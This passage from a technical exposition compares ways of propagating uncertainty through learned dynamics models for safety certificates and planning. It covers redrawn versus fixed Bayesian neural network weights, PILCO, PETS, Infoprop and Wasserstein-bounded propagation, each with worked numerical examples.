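where the posterior for the drift $\theta$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If $\theta$ is redrawn at every step, the variances add, and after 50 steps the standard deviation is $0.1\sqrt{50}$, or 0.71. If $\theta$ is fixed, $x_{50} = 50\,\theta$ and the standard deviation is 5.0. The chance of ending more than 2 from the start is about 0.5% with redrawing and 69% with a fixed $\theta$. From any given state, both versions make the same one-step prediction, so checking one-step ranges separately can't show which version is right.

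The same thing happens to the simplified cart, which covers 1.52 metres a second, with 5 centimetres of uncertainty about that distance and 5 centimetres of noise. Suppose it starts at 0.9 metres and has to be between 8 and 9 metres after five seconds. It misses in 0.16% of runs if the weights are redrawn at every step, and in 6.8% if they stay fixed. A certificate that the cart has at least a 99% chance of ending in that range would therefore be valid only for the model with redrawn weights.

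### Errors that cancel

Redrawing can also overstate the uncertainty. Suppose a controller overcorrects, so that the system jumps to the other side of its target at every step:

$$x_{k+1} = -x_k + \theta.$$

With a fixed $\theta$, the state alternates between 0 and $\theta$, so after 50 steps it is back at exactly 0. If $\theta$ is redrawn at every step, the standard deviation after 50 steps is again 0.71, and the chance of being more than 1 from the target is 16%.

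Most controllers fall between these extremes. If feedback multiplies each deviation by $a$, with $a$ between −1 and 1, then in the long run

$$\frac{\text{spread with fixed } \theta}{\text{spread with redrawn } \theta} = \sqrt{\frac{1+a}{1-a}}.$$

The ratio is 4.4 for $a = 0.9$, 1.7 for a controller that halves every deviation ($a = 0.5$), and 0.58 for $a = -0.5$. Strong feedback therefore makes the choice matter less.

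Redrawing the weights at every step is also too pessimistic when some tracks are dangerous at every step and the rest are harmless. Suppose the cart is safe under 95% of the posterior and falls at once under the other 5%. Its chance of surviving 50 steps is 95% if the weights are fixed, but $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%, if they are redrawn, because it then faces the 5% risk again at each step. Neither survival probability bounds the other in general, so a certificate for redrawn weights does not establish whether a system with fixed laws is safe.

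Redrawing the model at each step understates the spread less for a flexible model than for a single $\theta$, because a flexible model's errors can differ from place to place. In the earlier cart example, the Gaussian process has a bump width of 1 metre, so before any data its errors at points 1.5 metres apart have a correlation of about 0.32. If the cart moves 1.5 metres per step, keeping one function for the whole run makes the spread only about 1.3 times as large as redrawing does. At 10 centimetres per step, successive errors are nearly identical and the factor approaches 5 over a long run. Redrawing is therefore least accurate for slow movements and for quantities that affect every state, such as the overall friction.

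### What a certificate for fixed weights requires

A certificate for fixed weights needs the posterior probability of the weights that are safe along the whole trajectory. Wicker and colleagues don't derive one, but its form follows from their definitions. For a starting cell $q$, let $W_q$ be the set of weights under which every trajectory from $q$ reaches the goal safely within $N$ steps, provided that all the noise stays within the limit $\epsilon$. With $n$ state variables and a probability $\eta$ of staying within that limit, the success probability from any state in $q$ is at least

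$$\eta^{nN} \int_{W_q} p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

In the earlier two-step example, the cart had to move from cell A to cell B and then to the goal. The algorithm found weights with 90% of the posterior probability for the move from A and 95% for the move from B, which gave a certificate of 0.838. But every setting of the weights that takes the cart safely from A to B also takes it safely from B to the goal. If the weights stay the same for both steps, the excluded weights are therefore counted only once, and the certificate is $0.99^2 \times 0.90$, or 0.882.

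Finding $W_q$ is harder over long runs. If the engineer follows a box of weights from 1.45 to 1.55 metres, interval arithmetic widens the range of possible positions by 10 centimetres at every step, or by a metre over ten steps. She could use narrower boxes, but with 554 weights she would need far too many.

If the posterior consists of sampled networks, she can avoid this problem by running the backward recursion separately for each of 500 networks and averaging the results. Under any one network the process is Markov again, because there is nothing left to learn about the weights. This takes about as many network evaluations as a recursion that checks all 500 networks in every cell, but the computer has to store a table for each network. The average is a valid bound for those 500 networks. To get a bound for the posterior they came from, at 95% confidence, she would have to subtract about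 5.5 percentage points if the samples are independent.

This works only for a policy she has already chosen. The search for the policy with the highest bound requires each cell to have one best action at each time step. With fixed weights, the best push depends on the track, and a good policy would infer the track from how far the cart has slid. That requires memory, which a table of states and actions lacks. She could still use redrawn weights to choose the policy and then fixed weights to certify it.

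### What planning methods do

The methods that plan with uncertainty differ on this point, sometimes without discussing it. PILCO uses moment matching, which McAllister and Rasmussen (2016), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs*, set out in detail. If $X$ is the uncertain current state and action, and $f$ the uncertain dynamics function, the next state has mean and variance

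$$\mu' = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathbb{E}_f[f(X)]\big], \qquad \Sigma' = \operatorname{Var}_X\big(\mathbb{E}_f[f(X)]\big) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[\operatorname{Var}_f(f(X))\big].$$

The variance combines the existing spread, carried through the average prediction, with the model's uncertainty about the new step. The formula has no term for correlation between the error already in $X$ and the error in $f$. In the drift example, it adds 0.01 to the variance at each step and gives 0.71, the same result as redrawing.

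Replacing the true distribution with a Gaussian causes a separate error. In the loose-joint example, the cart ends up at 6 or 8 metres with equal probability. Moment matching replaces this with a bell curve centred on 7 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, which places 38% of the probability within half a metre of 7 metres, where the cart never stops. However, McAllister and Rasmussen note that moment matching gives the policy search smoother gradients and fewer poor local solutions than simulated particles would.

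Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, criticise PILCO for ignoring the correlation between successive errors, which makes it underestimate uncertainty at later steps. Their Deep PILCO samples whole dynamics functions and simulates particles with them, and they report a lower total cost than PILCO's. The spread is right only if each particle's position stays paired with its own network. Fitting one Gaussian to all the particles after every step and drawing new positions from it would lose that pairing and bring the drift example back to 0.71.

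Wicker and colleagues cite Depeweg and colleagues as a precedent for redrawing the weights at each step, but the algorithm Depeweg and colleagues published keeps each sampled network for an entire rollout and redraws only the noise and the random input $z$. In their equations, one line averages over the weights separately at each step, and the next line replaces this with a single average over the whole rollout, although the two are not equal in general.

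Chua and colleagues define both versions for PETS. In TS1, every particle switches to a randomly chosen network at each step. In TS∞, each particle keeps the same network throughout, which matches their assumption that the real dynamics don't change over time. TS∞ also lets a planner separate the two kinds of uncertainty over a whole rollout, whereas TS1 mixes them. In TS∞, the spread among particles that share a network is aleatoric, and the differences between the networks' averages are epistemic.

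Whether $\theta$ is redrawn at each step or kept fixed matters less for a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. In the drift example, the standard deviation after five steps is 0.22 with redrawing and 0.50 with a fixed $\theta$. This gap grows with the number of steps, so the choice matters more for a certificate that covers 50 steps.

### Infoprop: removing the model's uncertainty from the rollout

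Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) make the opposite criticism in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Most recent methods, including MBPO, redraw the network at each step of a rollout, which makes the simulated states more scattered than the real ones. Uneven rails affect the real cart's motion, but disagreement between networks does not. They want the rollouts used to train a policy to look like real runs.

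Their method, Infoprop, generates each step of a rollout as follows:

1. It computes the average prediction $\bar\mu$, the noise variance $\bar\Sigma$ and the disagreement $\hat\Sigma$ with the same formulas as UPSi.
2. It picks a network at random and draws a next state $\hat s$ from it, including noise.
3. It treats $\hat s$ as an inexact measurement of where the real system would have gone. The standard formula for combining a prediction with a measurement, the Kalman update, gives a Gaussian with mean $\bar\mu + K(\hat s - \bar\mu)$ and variance $(I-K)\bar\Sigma$, where $K = \bar\Sigma(\bar\Sigma + \hat\Sigma)^{-1}$.
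4. It draws the next state of the rollout from that Gaussian.

In one dimension, the total variance of the new state is

$$K^2(\bar\Sigma + \hat\Sigma) + (1-K)\bar\Sigma = \bar\Sigma,$$

so the disagreement drops out and only the estimated noise of the environment remains.

The variance $(I-K)\bar\Sigma$ from the third step is a warning signal. It is zero if the networks agree perfectly, since $\hat s$ then determines the noise exactly. After the cart's test run, noise and disagreement are both 5 centimetres, so $K$ is one half and the remaining standard deviation is 3.5 centimetres. Infoprop converts this variance into entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and sums the entropy along the rollout.

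A rollout stops when the entropy of a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of entropies on the recorded data. It also stops when the accumulated entropy exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile, which allows about 100 very accurate steps or fewer inaccurate ones. Both limits apply to each state variable separately.

Frauenknecht and colleagues compared simulated and real data on Hopper, the one-legged robot, after 120,000 steps of experience. MBPO's rollouts were widely scattered, though they were only 11 steps long. MACURA, the algorithm from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, produced rollouts that stayed closer to the real distribution but lasted at most 10 steps. Infoprop's rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and remained consistent with the real data. The comparison is based only on plots of individual state variables, but the difference is large.

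When used to train policies on several simulated robots, with five random seeds each, Infoprop did at least as well as MACURA and clearly better than MBPO. On a simulated humanoid, learning became unstable late in training, and Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the learner overfitted to the cleaner data. On Hopper, a stricter stopping rule produced the most accurate rollouts but made learning unstable. Layer normalisation, a standard way to stabilise a network's training, fixed the instability.

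For a safety estimate, removing the disagreement removes the very risk that the engineer wants to know about. Like UPSi, Infoprop assumes that the average prediction is correct. If it is wrong, the simulated carts all go wrong together. Suppose the drift example also has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Infoprop would then predict a spread of 0.07 after 50 steps, compared with 5.0 under the posterior with a fixed $\theta$. Its stopping rules wouldn't help, because the networks disagree equally everywhere, including on the recorded data that set the thresholds. (The case is extreme, since a few measurements would determine such a constant well.)

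Infoprop's rollouts provably follow the estimated distribution of the environment, and Infoprop measures how much they depend on uncertain predictions. Neither result bounds the probability of an accident, so Infoprop doesn't provide a safety certificate for a BNN, whether its weights are fixed or redrawn.

### Propagation with a proved error bound

*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different source of error, which is present even when the dynamics are known. Any practical method has to approximate the state's distribution over several non-linear steps, and the paper's method comes with a proven bound on the resulting error.

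They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance. If one pictures a probability distribution as a heap of sand, this is the smallest average distance over which someone would have to carry the sand to turn one heap into another. Formally, for distributions $P$ and $Q$ and a number $\rho \ge 1$,

$$\mathbb{W}_\rho(P, Q) = \left(\inf_{\gamma \in \Gamma(P,Q)} \int \|x-y\|^\rho \, d\gamma(x,y)\right)^{1/\rho},$$

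where $\Gamma(P,Q)$ contains all possible plans for moving $P$ onto $Q$. Shifting a distribution by 10 centimetres without changing its shape gives a distance of 10 centimetres. The experiments use $\rho = 2$, which gives long moves extra weight.

At each step, the method divides the possible states and noise values into regions and replaces each region with a single point that carries the region's probability. It then sends the points through the dynamics, which is easy because there are finitely many. Let $\theta_t$ now be the bound on the error at step $t$, let $\varepsilon$ be the most that replacing regions with points adds, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch a distance. In its simplest form, the bound follows

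$$\theta_{t+1} = L\,(\theta_t + \varepsilon).$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 2 centimetres and $L = 1.3$, errors compound, and the bound reaches 1.1 metres after ten steps. With $L = 0.5$, old errors shrink at each step, so the bound never exceeds $L\varepsilon/(1-L)$, which is 2 centimetres.

The full theorem is often much tighter for non-linear systems. Where the dynamics stretch distances a lot but the system rarely goes, it can replace the stretching factor with a fixed allowance, weighted by the probability of being there. Figueiredo and colleagues tested it on a small neural network, on Mountain Car (a simulated car in a valley) and on a linear system of four water tanks. They estimated the actual distance from 500,000 simulated samples:

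| System | Estimated distance, step 50 | Proved bound, step 1 | Proved bound, step 10 | Proved bound, step 50 | Bound from $L$ alone, step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.010 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.356 |
| Mountain Car | 0.068 | 0.055 | 3.00 | 3.18 | $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Water tanks | 0.077 | 0.152 | 0.517 | 0.479 | 0.479 |

At step 50, the proved bounds are 6 to 47 times the estimated distances. All three bounds level off. The neural network and the tanks contract distances, so earlier errors shrink. Mountain Car does not contract them, and its bound levels off only because the car's state is confined to a limited range. The approximation was good on all three systems, and on one it also reproduced a distribution with two peaks, which moment matching would have merged into one.

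To get from a distance to a safety probability, the engineer can use a margin. If the approximate distribution puts probability $\hat p$ within a distance $r$ of the unsafe states, the true probability of being unsafe at step $t$ is at most

$$\hat p + \left(\frac{\theta_t}{r}\right)^{\rho}.$$

If the error bound is 2 centimetres and the simulation puts no probability within 20 centimetres of the cliff, the risk at that step is at most 1%. But a reach-avoid certificate has to cover every step, and simply adding a 1% bound for each of thirty steps gives a bound of 30%.

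These results don't directly provide a certificate for a BNN with fixed weights either. The theorem assumes known dynamics and noise that is independent from step to step. Treating the weights as part of the noise would satisfy the independence condition, but it would redraw them at every step, as Wicker and colleagues do. Treating them as extra state variables that never change would keep them fixed, but the puck's state would grow from 4 variables to 558, too many for a manageable number of points to represent well. The errors in the weights would also never shrink, because each step leaves the weights unchanged.

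A workable alternative is to apply the method separately to each sampled network and average the risk bounds. Figueiredo and colleagues don't try this, and how useful it is would depend on the system. For the simplified cart, each position carries over in full to the next second, so $L$ is 1 and the error bound grows by $\varepsilon$ per step. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 centimetres, the error bound reaches 15 centimetres after thirty steps. Even if the approximate distribution stayed half a metre from the cliff under every network, the bound on the risk at the last step alone would be 9%.
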